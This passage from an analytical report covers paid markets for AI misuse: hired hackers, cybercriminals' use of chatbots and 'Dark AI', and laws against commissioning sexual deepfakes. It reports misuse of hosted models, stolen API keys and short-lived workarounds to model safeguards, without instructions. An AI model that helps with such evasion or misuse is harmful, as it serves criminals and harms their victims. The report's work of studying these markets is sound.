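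Customers in this trade are sometimes sellers themselves. *Towards Automatic Discovery of Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2018) describes members of Hack Forums, a large site, who bought one thing and then sold another. One member bought a doxing service, which digs up someone's private details, and later sold a stolen account with a rare username. Members who sold attacks on websites had bought from nine kinds of supplier, including hired hackers. Even skilled operators may therefore pay for skills they lack, much as unskilled requesters do.

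### Test purchases of hacked accounts

Sellers can advertise break-ins they can't carry out. For *Hack for Hire* (2019), Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego and Google tested sellers by posing as customers. They approached 27 services, most of which advertised in Russian, and placed 34 orders to get into Gmail accounts.

The researchers invented the victims and gave each one a Gmail account full of emails adapted from the archive of the collapsed energy company Enron, along with a website and a spouse or colleague whom an attacker could impersonate. Logging in to any of the accounts required a code sent by text message. The researchers used a new victim for each order, so they knew which service was behind each attack, and Google recorded the login attempts.

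| What happened | Number of services |
|---|---|
| The service never replied | 10 |
| It replied but refused the job | 9 |
| It appeared to be a scam | 3 |
| It attacked but never logged in | 2 |
| It logged in | 3 |

Only three of the 27 services got into an account. A customer contacting them in random order would have needed to try seven on average to find one that worked ((27 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 7). Some services that refused said they no longer hacked Gmail, although they still advertised it. One scam website showed a *Matrix*-style progress bar, then asked for money to unlock a password it had not stolen.

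Commissioning a deepfake was much more reliable than hiring a hacker. Requesters paid out on 84% of Civitai's bounties, for example. The comparison is rough, but the gap makes sense because a hacker has to get past Google's defences and usually fool the victim too.

Four of the five services that attacked asked for no money in advance, so a failed attack didn't necessarily cost the customer anything. Advertised prices ranged from $23 to $500, but the four orders that ended with a login cost between $307 and $460. One service had advertised $123 and charged $383. Another supplied a correct password for $100, asked for more money to get past the text-message code, and stopped replying once the researchers had paid.

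Nearly all the attacks relied on phishing, in which the attacker sends a message that tricks the victim into typing a password into a fake login page. The researchers played the victims, clicking on links and sometimes supplying the codes, so the results don't show how often a real person would fall for the messages. According to Google's records, when the three successful services attacked real people, they produced a valid text-message code for only 34% of the accounts.

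Google also found that these services had targeted 372 accounts over seven months in 2018, an average of about 13 a week. This is a minimum, because Google could count only the people who had entered a password. Mirian and colleagues call the market small and immature.

They also tracked advertised prices. One of the successful services charged $123 for a Gmail account in early 2017 and $384 by October 2018. The researchers suggest that the price rose because better security had made the work harder, or because fewer customers were sharing the fixed costs. If security was the reason, defenders can make hacking too expensive for some buyers even when they can't stop the best operators.

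A later report, Google's *Countering hack-for-hire groups*, describes similar phishing by hired hackers. Google's investigators also found a public website that offered to break into email and social media accounts and advertised its good reviews. They tracked attackers and did not place orders, so the report doesn't give the rate at which hackers delivered what buyers ordered. No published study seems to have repeated the purchases since language models became widely available, so the best measurement of this market predates ChatGPT by about four years.

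### What AI changed on the forums

Hughes and colleagues provide the fullest evidence of how AI has affected ordinary cybercriminals. They searched CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting AI to write a program from a plain description). They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Software sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers analysed about 3,200 of them. One of the researchers then read more than 20,000 further discussions.

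Beginners got little out of AI. Many asked for free access to "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as willing to help with crime, but the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used them to learn hacking or build working tools. Several experienced members said that a person who can't code won't know what to ask for or how to fix the result. When one member posted instructions for hiding malware with help from DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, another replied that such methods would make a security analyst's job easy. Beginners already had ready-made scripts, which usually worked better. Many also valued the company of other hackers, which a chatbot couldn't replace.

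Established members found AI more useful, but mainly to save time on ordinary programming. The researchers found no serious malware for sale with a language model built into it, and no market in AI tools for running botnets or booters, though some sellers advertised fairly trivial products as written with AI.

Some sellers of Dark AI were unimpressed by it. The apparent developers of one much-publicised chatbot wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get the same results from GPT-J, the free open-weight model it used.

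AI did catch on among people whose schemes already depended on volume. They used it to fill websites with articles that attract advertising money, write ebooks, and hold conversations in romance scams. This forum trade also overlaps with the trade in sexual deepfakes. In 2023, one seller offered AI-made nude images of any woman for $1 each, or 90 for $75.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI had not seriously disrupted cybercrime by the end of 2025, and their main advice is "don't panic". Their best argument is that most cybercrime reuses old code, so writing code was rarely what held a criminal business back. The hard parts were finding customers, getting the money out and avoiding bans. Even a much better coding assistant wouldn't solve those problems. An AI agent that could run the business might solve some of them, but the forums showed almost no sign of anyone using agents that way.

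The study period runs from the original ChatGPT to GPT-5 and Claude 4. It ends before Claude Mythos Preview, which comes close to the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a report from Claude's developer, Anthropic. The study's findings about the forums are convincing for that period, but they don't show what happened in 2026.

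The researchers also studied only forums that anyone can join. They argue that if AI had transformed hacking, people would by now be selling tools and guides on these forums. This argument is reasonable for sellers, who have to advertise somewhere, but weaker for people who use AI privately. Also, because the researchers selected threads that contained AI terms, they would usually have missed an advert for ordinary-looking malware if the seller didn't mention having made it with AI.

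### Sellers who rely on AI

Developers of hosted models can detect some of the people who use their models to make malware for sale. Anthropic (2025) describes a seller in the UK who used Claude to develop ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. The seller began advertising on several dark-web forums in January 2025 or earlier. The ransomware cost $400, a full kit with a control panel $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software $1,200. Anthropic believes the seller couldn't have written or repaired the difficult parts without Claude.

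If Anthropic is right that the seller lacked the necessary skill, AI had turned an unskilled person into a supplier, which Hughes and colleagues did not see happening on the forums. But Anthropic based its judgement on the seller's requests to Claude, and a competent programmer may also ask for help with everything. Anthropic doesn't say how many copies the seller sold or whether any customer used one successfully. The products were also ready-made, and the closest the seller came to made-to-order work was offering to disguise customers' programs privately.

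The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew Windows well but left much of the programming to Claude. Copies of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. This fits the forum members' view that AI speeds up people who are already skilled.

Guru and colleagues studied a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match against ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Malware development was the most common use, found in 560 accounts (67%). Only 54 (6.5%) used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, a later and harder stage of an attack.

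The researchers also gave each account a risk score based on the user's apparent threat, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Because the score adds its components, an account can score fairly high even if its user hasn't harmed anybody. The score also doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

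A shorter article on the same data, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes this as a sign that skill now matters less. That may be right, but Anthropic counted the techniques people used Claude for, and a beginner can try 16 without doing any of them well.

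The 832 accounts can't show how common any of this is among criminals, because everyone in the group was already using Claude for hacking. The forum study has nearly the opposite problem, since many of the people in it only talked about AI. Neither source shows how many people were working for paying customers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026, almost entirely after the forum study ended. In one case, a French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 political organisations, media outlets and related bodies, and got into at least 14. In another, a small group that included two Chinese undergraduates had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products. One of their automated searches found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Hughes and colleagues had found no credible account of anyone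 doing this by the end of 2025.

Anthropic doesn't report that these people sold their services, and it says it picked its most notable cases rather than typical ones. The attacks mostly used familiar methods such as stolen passwords and phishing, but Anthropic argues that AI now lets one person do work that used to take a team. It found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so these cases don't show what a criminal could do with the best AI available.

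The same report includes a clearer example of commissioned work, though it involves propaganda rather than hacking. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that appeared to change its political line depending on who was paying. The agency used Claude to write or rewrite articles and published at least 8,913 of them in about 20 languages. Anthropic couldn't confirm who the customers were. Most of the articles attracted little visible interest, so the customers may have gained little from them.

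### Hosted models and open-weight models

Operators who make sexual images to order mostly use open-weight models, but the evidence suggests hackers generally prefer hosted ones. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members mostly adopted mainstream products. Some turned to open-weight models they could run offline, but these were generally slower and worse, and needed expensive hardware.

Anthropic's figures can't show whether criminals prefer hosted models to free ones, because the company sees only people who use Claude. Criminals' efforts to get access to hosted models are better evidence, since they would hardly go to such trouble if a free model worked equally well. Anthropic describes a trade in stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a hosted model and charge it to the owner's account. With a stolen key, a hacker can run attacks at someone else's expense and under someone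 else's name. One criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased version of Claude.

Hackers can also use a hosted model for much of their programming because the work looks innocent. A script that sorts emails or manages a database is the same whether a criminal or a shopkeeper uses it, so the model has no obvious reason to refuse. People find ways around safeguards for more openly criminal requests, but forum members complain that these workarounds rarely last more than a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards have made it meaningfully harder for beginners to use AI for cybercrime on a large scale.

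Open-weight models are still used in this trade. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), researchers searched three forums for the names of "uncensored" models, which answer requests that mainstream ones refuse. They collected 16,106 listings and, after filtering out irrelevant ones, found 32 that mentioned such models. Twenty promoted applications built on the models. In the other 12, skilled members explained how to set up a similar tool at home, which would save readers from buying one.

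*Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (Rapid7, 2026) surveyed subscriptions to criminal chatbots. Rapid7 sells protection against cybercrime and has a commercial interest in making the threat look serious, but its assessment of these products is fairly unflattering. The report found that most resell access to a commercial model or use an adapted open-weight one. Several current products called WormGPT share only a name with the 2023 original and run on models such as Grok, which is hosted, or Mixtral, which is open-weight. Basic subscriptions start at a few dozen dollars, while systems for professionals can cost thousands.

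These subscriptions are self-service tools, so a subscriber isn't commissioning anything. Buyers also can't be sure which model they are getting, since a seller's description is weak evidence of what a chatbot runs on. Anthropic found one group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent requests to a different model, and stole customers' login details.

Hackers and makers of sexual images probably choose different models mainly because they need different levels of capability. An open-weight image model that makes a convincing picture today will still make one next year, but a hacker's code has to work against defences that keep changing. Hackers therefore benefit from using the best model available, at least while open-weight models remain behind. Developers of hosted models also tend to refuse sexual images of real people outright, while they have to allow most programming.

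The developer of a hosted model may notice when a hacker uses it. Anthropic knew about the ransomware seller only because the seller used Claude. If the seller had run an open-weight model on their own computer, the adverts might have been the only visible sign of the business.

### Price, speed and the number of sellers

No published price series for hired break-ins covers the years since ChatGPT's release, and the one from Mirian and colleagues ends in 2018. Anthropic gives the ransomware seller's prices but none for similar products made without AI, and Rapid7 warns that the subscription prices it collected are volatile. AI probably reduces the operator's cost per job, but customers benefit only if operators have to compete on price, and the test purchases suggest that competent operators were hard to find.

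Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge for AI-made nude images to measure whether safeguards work. Effective safeguards should push the price up by making the work harder. Researchers could also track prices for malware or hacked accounts, though security improvements would also affect those prices.

The evidence that AI has made attacks faster is stronger. Anthropic describes criminals who used AI to go from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. It doesn't give timings for comparable attacks without AI, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Some orders also can't be completed much faster, because they depend on when the victim opens an email. The services that Mirian and colleagues hired sent about ten emails on average over up to 25 days.

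It isn't clear whether the number of sellers has grown. The ransomware seller may be a newcomer, but one case doesn't establish a trend, and Hughes and colleagues saw no new market on the forums before 2026. Counting brands would be misleading because many services share the same model. A 2023 study by Lin and colleagues, which Hughes and colleagues cite, found only eight models behind the 212 criminal AI services it examined.

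AI could even reduce demand for operators. Rapid7 argues that more people can now do tasks that used to require outside help, and some of them would previously have paid for that help. The number of commissions might then fall while the number of attacks stayed the same or rose.

Economic pressure could also increase the supply of operators. In late 2025 one forum member complained that freelance web development no longer paid, because people with little skill were using AI to build websites and selling their services on Fiverr and Upwork. Hughes and colleagues worry that layoffs in the software industry will push experienced programmers towards fraud and other underground work. These programmers, unlike the beginners on the forums, would know how to use AI to write and test code.

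## Laws against requesting, making and hosting

Lawmakers first punished people who shared sexual deepfakes. Those laws miss much of a commissioning market, because the requester may never share the image and the operator may send it to only one person. England and Wales now also punish people for requesting them. US federal law still focuses on publication, and the European Union has banned some AI systems and uses.

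### Requesters

Asking for a sexual deepfake of an adult without that adult's consent has been a crime in England and Wales since 6 February 2026. Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* created the offence, but the government was slow to bring the section into force. It did so after the controversy over sexualised images made with Grok, according to *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, a briefing by the law firm Wiggin.

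A person commits the offence by intentionally requesting a "purported intimate image" of someone who doesn't consent to the request, unless the requester reasonably believes that they do. The image has to look like a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state. A court considers what the requester did to find out about consent when it decides whether the belief was reasonable. A man who orders such pictures of his wife without asking her could therefore be guilty.

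A man in Leeds who posts a colleague's photograph on a forum and offers $50 for a nude version commits the offence even if nobody replies. The request doesn't have to be addressed to anyone in particular, so the offence covers bounties and public request threads. It also covers requesters who accept an offer or meet its conditions, for example by ordering a gig on Fiverr or following the rules in an operator's 4chan thread. Asking for a particular detail to be included in an image, if somebody makes one, is a separate offence, so a person who adds suggestions to a stranger's request can be guilty too.

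A requesting offence lets prosecutors charge a customer who never uses a model. If only making the image were a crime, they would have to show that the customer had encouraged or helped the maker, who might be anonymous and in a country where the work is legal. With a requesting offence, they need to prove who sent the message, what it asked for and that there was no consent. They don't have to find the maker or the image, which is important because public threads seldom show whether anybody completed the order.

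A requester in England commits the offence even if the operator they hire is abroad, but the offence doesn't make the foreign operator liable.

The maximum penalty is six months in prison, a fine or both. The maximum prison term would rise to 51 weeks if the government brought into force an unused sentencing provision from 2003. Magistrates' courts usually can't try a minor offence unless the case starts within six months of it. For this offence, prosecutors have up to three years, as long as they start within six months of having enough evidence. If police seize an operator's computer and find two-year-old orders on it, they can still pursue the customers.

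The press doesn't seem to have reported any conviction for requesting by early December 2026. Some may have gone unreported, since magistrates' court cases often get little coverage.

The wording fits requests for pictures better than requests for tools. Most bounties on Civitai asked for LoRAs, and someone who asks for a LoRA of a clothed woman hasn't obviously requested an intimate image. Prosecutors could use other evidence, such as private messages, to argue that the requester wanted one. Later using the LoRA to make a sexual image is a crime under the same Act, but the requester does this at home, where nobody is likely to see it.

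### Operators

Section 138 also makes it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. Creating and requesting carry the same maximum penalty, so an operator who makes these images for a living faces no higher maximum for each one than a customer who orders one. Sending the file to the customer is probably another offence. The law firm Kingsley Napley explains that the Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent.

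Images of children come under older laws with much heavier penalties. In October 2024 a judge at Bolton Crown Court sentenced Hugh Nelson, 27, to 18 years in prison and a further six years on licence. Nelson had used AI software to make child abuse images for customers he met in online chatrooms. Some sent him photographs of real children, including children they knew, and paid him to make the images. He was caught after he quoted a price of £80 to an undercover police officer.

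Nelson admitted making and distributing indecent images, encouraging the rape of children under 13, and attempting to incite a boy under 16 to engage in a sexual act. The 18-year sentence therefore covers much more than making images for money. He had earned about £5,000 in 18 months, or roughly £64 a week. Operators on Civitai also earned very little, but they faced much less legal risk. Nelson's case suggests that some people will do this work for low pay even when it could send them to prison for years.

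### When the operator delivers in private

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, is the first US federal law to make publishing sexual deepfakes a crime. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the person depicted is an adult and three if the person is a child. The Act doesn't mention requesting or making the images. The table shows how both countries' laws apply to a single order for a deepfake of an adult.

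| Step | England and Wales | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| The requester asks for the image | Requesting offence | Not covered |
| The operator makes it | Creation offence | Not covered |
| The operator sends it privately | Probably a sharing offence | Unclear |
| The requester keeps it | No specific offence in these Acts | Not covered |
| The requester posts it publicly | Sharing offence | Publication offence, if it meets the Act's other tests |
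| The requester threatens to post it | Threat offence | Threat offence, if meant to intimidate, coerce, extort or distress |

The third row is unclear because Congress didn't define "publish". The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that a court might use the dictionary meaning, "to make something generally known". Sending a file to one person by email or direct message might then not count as publishing. One federal court has treated direct messages on Twitter as publishing, but under a different part of the law, and the appeal court upheld the result for other reasons. If a judge found the word ambiguous, a long-standing legal principle would favour the defendant.

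Even if private delivery counts as publishing, prosecutors have to show that the defendant intended the publication to cause harm or that it did cause harm. An operator who sends a picture to a paying stranger can plausibly claim to have wanted only the money. The woman in the picture may never learn that it exists, which makes it hard to show that sending it harmed her.

The image must also be realistic enough that a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real one. A skilled operator's work would pass that test, but a clumsy fake from a cheap app might not.

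Other laws may fill some of these gaps, since several US states have their own deepfake laws and prosecutors can charge related crimes such as stalking. Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that the first person convicted under the Act, James Strahler of Ohio, received a 15-year sentence. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so most of that sentence must have been for the other crimes. He appears to have made the images himself, so the case doesn't show how a court would treat an operator who delivers images to a customer.

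### Operators and the EU ban

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps has applied since 2 December 2026. It amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the ban prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system, not just an app, to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. Use is prohibited only when the user intends to make such images.

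The ban can apply to an operator who runs a general tool such as Stable Diffusion at home, even though it isn't a nudification app. The introduction to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the ban extends to people who use "lawful AI systems not intended to generate or manipulate such material" for this purpose, and to people who get round a system's safeguards.

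Whether the operator gets paid may matter more, because the ban on use applies to "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which predate this amendment, list the same exclusion. Someone who takes regular paid orders on Fiverr would probably count as a professional. The unpaid "wizards" on 4chan probably wouldn't, even though the people in their pictures are harmed just as much. A hobbyist who wins a few dollars in a bounty is harder to classify.

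The requester isn't covered unless they use the system themselves, and someone who uses an app at home for their own purposes may fall under the personal exclusion. National criminal laws can still apply to these people. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, and the final version may clarify some of this.

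### Venues and hosts

Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has also required sites and apps that mainly carry material from their users to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, enforces these requirements.

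This rule helps someone who finds a deepfake of herself on a public forum. It does little about an image commissioned through private messages, because she has to know the image exists and tell the site where it is. The rule doesn't cover email. It also gives her no obvious way to remove a LoRA or a request for an image that nobody has made yet, since neither is an intimate picture of her.

In June 2026 US authorities used the Act to seize two deepfake sites, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com. The US Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes this as the first domain seizure under the Act. Italian police had told the Americans about the site, and the Americans shared their evidence with France, where police arrested the alleged administrator in Nice.

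The Paris prosecutor's office (Parquet de Paris, 2026) reported that CFAKE, a site dating from 2007, held more than 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of about 14,000 people. Users added around 50 items a day, and the site had almost 4 million views a month. Police seized cryptocurrency worth €48,521, which prosecutors described as advertising income. The announcement doesn't mention paid requests, so the seizures shut down a large public collection, and possibly a showcase for operators, rather than a known commissioning market.

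Prosecutors sent the man for trial on 7 July on two charges. The first, complicity in distributing sexual deepfakes, carries up to three years when the distribution is online. The second, running an online platform that enables illegal transactions, carries up to seven. The second charge could be more useful against a commissioning market, because such a market arranges transactions.

English law deals less directly with the sites that host requests. The Online Safety Act requires social media companies to take steps to keep illegal intimate images off their services, but a page of requests may contain only ordinary photographs and text. Parliament also excluded the requesting offence from certain laws against encouraging or assisting crime, which probably makes it harder to prosecute a site's owner for helping people to post requests. Prosecutors might still argue that the owner helped operators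 to make the images.

### Toolmakers

Britain has a separate offence covering the tools. Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer "a thing" for use in creating sexual deepfakes, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the thing was for that use. Defendants can avoid conviction if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent.

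A LoRA trained to produce nude pictures of a named actress would fairly clearly count. A LoRA of her face alone is harder to judge, and the answer might depend on how the seller advertised it. A general image model such as Stable Diffusion is harder still, because most people use it for other things.

The Act defines a "thing" to include a service. Read literally, this definition could cover an operator who advertises custom deepfakes on Telegram, even though the customer never gets any software. The operator would then face up to three years in prison for making the offer, compared with six months for making an image. Parliament may have meant only automated services, and a court would have to decide.

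The offence also applies to British nationals and companies abroad, but not to foreign sellers abroad. A company that only stores a user's file is protected if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. Hugging Face, where users re-uploaded thousands of LoRAs under meaningless names, could probably have relied on that protection until someone told it what the files were.

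The EU ban prohibits companies from supplying systems whose purpose is to make non-consensual intimate images. It also prohibits them from supplying more general systems that lack reasonable safeguards, if such images are a foreseeable result that users can get repeatedly without "significant technical modification". *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

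If adding a LoRA counts as a significant modification, the developer of the original model may not be responsible for what the two produce together. If it doesn't, almost every open-weight image model could be at risk, because adding a LoRA takes a few clicks. A developer can't add a new filter to copies that people have already downloaded, but under the law, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the developer released the system, including whether it was open source.

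AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) points out that nobody can guarantee that users won't get round a safeguard, and warns about making companies liable for every conceivable use. Lawmakers partly met this concern by requiring "reasonable and adequate" safeguards rather than perfect ones. That standard seems sensible for hosted models, but it has little effect on what operators usually use, which is an older open-weight model already on a home computer. For those copies, the rules on requesting, making and use will matter more than the rules on supply.

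### Private chats, foreign sellers and lawful adult work

All these laws are weaker when people can make their deals where the police can't see them, and a law against public requests might just push requesters to Telegram. That would still have some value, since people who don't already know an operator would have more trouble finding one in private, and a stranger in a chatroom may be a police officer, as in Nelson's case. Private deals also leave records. If an operator keeps old messages, they can identify customers, and in England each message could be evidence of a crime. But police may not consider these cases a high priority, since the maximum sentence is six months.

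Foreign sellers are harder to prosecute. England prosecutes the customer at home instead, which works only if police can identify the customer. Countries can also cooperate against a seller or site owner, as they did in the CFAKE case, but the alleged administrator lived in France, which has suitable laws and works closely with the United States. Someone in a less cooperative country would have faced a much lower risk of prosecution. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, also objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that European companies can still export AI systems that are banned inside the EU. EDRi thinks lawmakers rushed the ban and used the wrong procedure, although it doesn't dispute that the harm is real.

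The laws mostly allow legitimate sexual images, such as pictures that performers commission of themselves or that sellers make of invented women. The English offences don't apply if the person depicted consents, and the EU ban covers only identifiable people who haven't given explicit consent. Operators who serve adult performers must start checking who their customers are, which takes time and may put some customers off. That seems reasonable, because otherwise operators would have to take a stranger's word that the woman in the photograph has agreed.

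The 48-hour rule is more likely to affect lawful work. Cole notes that free speech advocates fear people will misuse it to censor material. The law protects a site from claims if it removes an image in good faith, even if the image was legal, but a site that wrongly keeps one up can face a penalty. A cautious company will therefore remove images when in doubt. Somebody who dislikes a performer could exploit this by posing as the person in her pictures and asking for their removal. The request must include a signature and a statement of good faith, which might deter some false claims, but a site with two days to respond may not check each request carefully.

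### Whether the laws deter anyone

Nobody has published a study of whether the English offence has reduced requests. Researchers could compare requests from Britain with those from elsewhere before and after February 2026, but most forum posts don't show where the poster lives. They could also ask operators whether they now have fewer British customers, or whether those customers have become more careful.

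The best evidence on the American law comes from Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, who found no sign that it reduced deepfake posts in the months after Congress passed it. But when their data end, no one had been convicted and the 48-hour rule was still eight months from taking effect, so they could test only whether the law's passage deterred people. The law might work better once people have seen others go to prison.

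Enforcement has increased since then. Strahler was sentenced and CFAKE was seized. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) reports that US authorities also arrested two men in May 2026 over thousands of published deepfakes. It also notes that seizing a site leaves the models and the demand in place. All of these cases involved publication, so a requester who never posts anything could reasonably conclude that they are not a police target.

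Companies may be easier to deter than individuals. Civitai cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the AI Act when it removed models of real people, though it was also under pressure from payment companies. 4chan closed its Adult Requests board in the month the 48-hour rule took effect, which suggests a connection but doesn't establish one.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day into the EU ban, that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites. One day is too short to judge a law, because regulators need time to build cases. But Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* had raised doubts about enforcement before the ban took effect, and website owners outside Europe may expect that nobody will pursue them.

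Requesters may be easier to deter than operators. Most requesters on MrDeepFakes posted only once, so they were probably occasional buyers. Someone with a job and a family might decide against it on learning that the request alone is a crime. That would depend on people knowing about the law and thinking they could be caught, and a few well-publicised convictions of ordinary customers would probably do more to achieve both than a longer maximum sentence.

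## What makes misuse work easy or hard to buy

The law is only one obstacle to buying harmful AI outputs. The requester may be unable to tell whether the product works, or may not know how to use it. Operators may find the job too risky or too slow for the money. The table compares the markets on five features that seem to explain most of the differences between them. The ratings are rough judgements, and an operator's risk depends heavily on the country.

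| Market | Can the buyer judge the output? | Usable without further skill? | What the operator risks | Can repeat trade build a reputation? | Custom labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai bounties | Yes, before choosing a winner | Images yes, LoRAs after some learning | Unpaid work or a ban | Somewhat | Low |
| MrDeepFakes paid requests | Yes, on delivery | Yes | Little, before the recent laws | Yes, with badges and reviews | High in 2023 |
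| Fiverr gigs | Yes, on delivery | Yes, for images | A ban, or prosecution in some countries | Yes, with reviews | Low to moderate |
| Fraud services on Telegram | Often only by using them | Varies | Prosecution or a lost deposit | Yes, alongside deposits | Low for software, high for live calls |
| Hired email break-ins | Yes, by logging in | Yes | Prosecution | Weakly | High |
| Made-to-order malware | Only with expertise | Rarely | Prosecution | Somewhat, on forums | High, though AI reduces it |

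Sexual images have nearly every feature that makes misuse work easy to buy. Customers need no training to see that a face looks wrong, and they can misuse the picture as soon as it arrives. Hired account break-ins are also easy to check, because the customer either gets into the account or doesn't, but few of the services that researchers tested could deliver one.

Operators do best with jobs that need a moderate amount of custom labour. If a job needs almost none, customers can use a self-service tool instead of paying an operator, as has happened with simple nude stills. Few people can afford a job that takes weeks. As models improve, customers can do more of the moderate jobs with self-service tools too.

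### Why it matters whether buyers can judge the goods

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how the quality of goods on sale can fall when only sellers know how good they are. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, or "lemons", so both sell at the same price. That price is too low for people with good cars, who keep them. The cars still on sale are then worse on average, so buyers offer even less.

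Suppose half the sellers of a hacking program offer one that works, which is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $60 to produce. The other half sell worthless copies that cost nothing to produce. A buyer who can't tell the difference will pay at most $50, the average value. Honest sellers can't supply the program for that, so they leave, and only the worthless copies remain. If 80% of sellers were honest, buyers would pay up to $80 and the market would survive. At least 60% must be honest for the price to cover the $60 production cost.

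Akerlof's own model is bleaker, because quality varies continuously. Imagine programs whose value to their sellers is spread evenly from nothing to $100, and buyers who value each one at half as much again. At a price of $80, only people whose program is worth less than $80 to them will sell. Those programs are worth $40 on average to the sellers and $60 to the buyers, so nobody will pay $80. If the price drops to $60, the better programs disappear and the average value to buyers drops to $45. At any price p, the average value to a buyer is

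3/2 × p/2 = 3p/4

This is always less than p, so no program sells at any price, even though each has a potential buyer who values it more than its owner does.

Akerlof counted this lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated customers lose. But when the goods are hacking tools, the loss of trade benefits everyone else.

*Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, a 2009 paper by the Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio, applied the argument to chat channels where criminals traded stolen card numbers, phishing kits and hijacked computers. Buyers there had little reliable evidence about what they were buying or from whom. Some sellers showed screenshots of bank balances, which anybody can edit, and a seller exposed as a cheat could come back under a new name. Someone buying a stolen login also needed to be its only buyer, but had no way to check. Software was even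 harder to trust, because some phishing kits contained hidden code that also sent the stolen passwords to the kit's author.

Participants called the cheats "rippers". Herley and Florêncio treat them as a tax on every deal and use the price of card numbers to illustrate how high it could be. Say a working number yields $35 on average and sells for $3.50, and buyers insist on doubling their money. If q is the share of numbers that are worthless, then

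35 × (1 − q) = 7

which makes q 0.8. Buyers of 1,000 numbers would spend $3,500, of which $2,800 would go to rippers and only $700 to people selling working numbers.

The result depends heavily on the $35 figure, which assumes that banks stop 90% of the fraud. If they stopped 98%, a working number would yield $7, and the same price would imply that there were no rippers. None of their source studies observed a completed sale. Herley and Florêncio argue more convincingly that criminals who find a reliable partner keep dealing with that person, so the valuable trade happens in private and the open channels are left to newcomers and people hoping to cheat them.

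A market full of cheats can still harm outsiders, because newcomers keep trying to make money. Herley and Florêncio mention a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,731.88, which is surely much less than it cost everyone else to filter, store and delete them.

Sexual deepfakes mostly avoid the lemons problem because an operator can't easily pass off a bad video as a good one. The operator can still take the money and disappear. Civitai's bounties protect the customer from both bad videos and operators who disappear.

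This also affects whether outsiders could sabotage a market. Herley and Florêncio discuss an earlier proposal to flood the card trade with worthless numbers. If a number costs the seller $1.00 to obtain and yields the buyer $1.50, doubling the supply with worthless numbers cuts the average yield to $0.75, so trade should stop. They point out that rippers were already doing this. Decoys would achieve much less on a bounty board, where requesters could ignore the bad entries.

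### Many requesters and few operators

Repeat trade is the usual protection against cheats, but it does little for someone who buys only once. Herley and Florêncio note that without a trustworthy public reputation system, a seller who deals honestly with a customer earns the trust of that customer only. An occasional buyer therefore depends on other people's reviews or on already knowing the seller.

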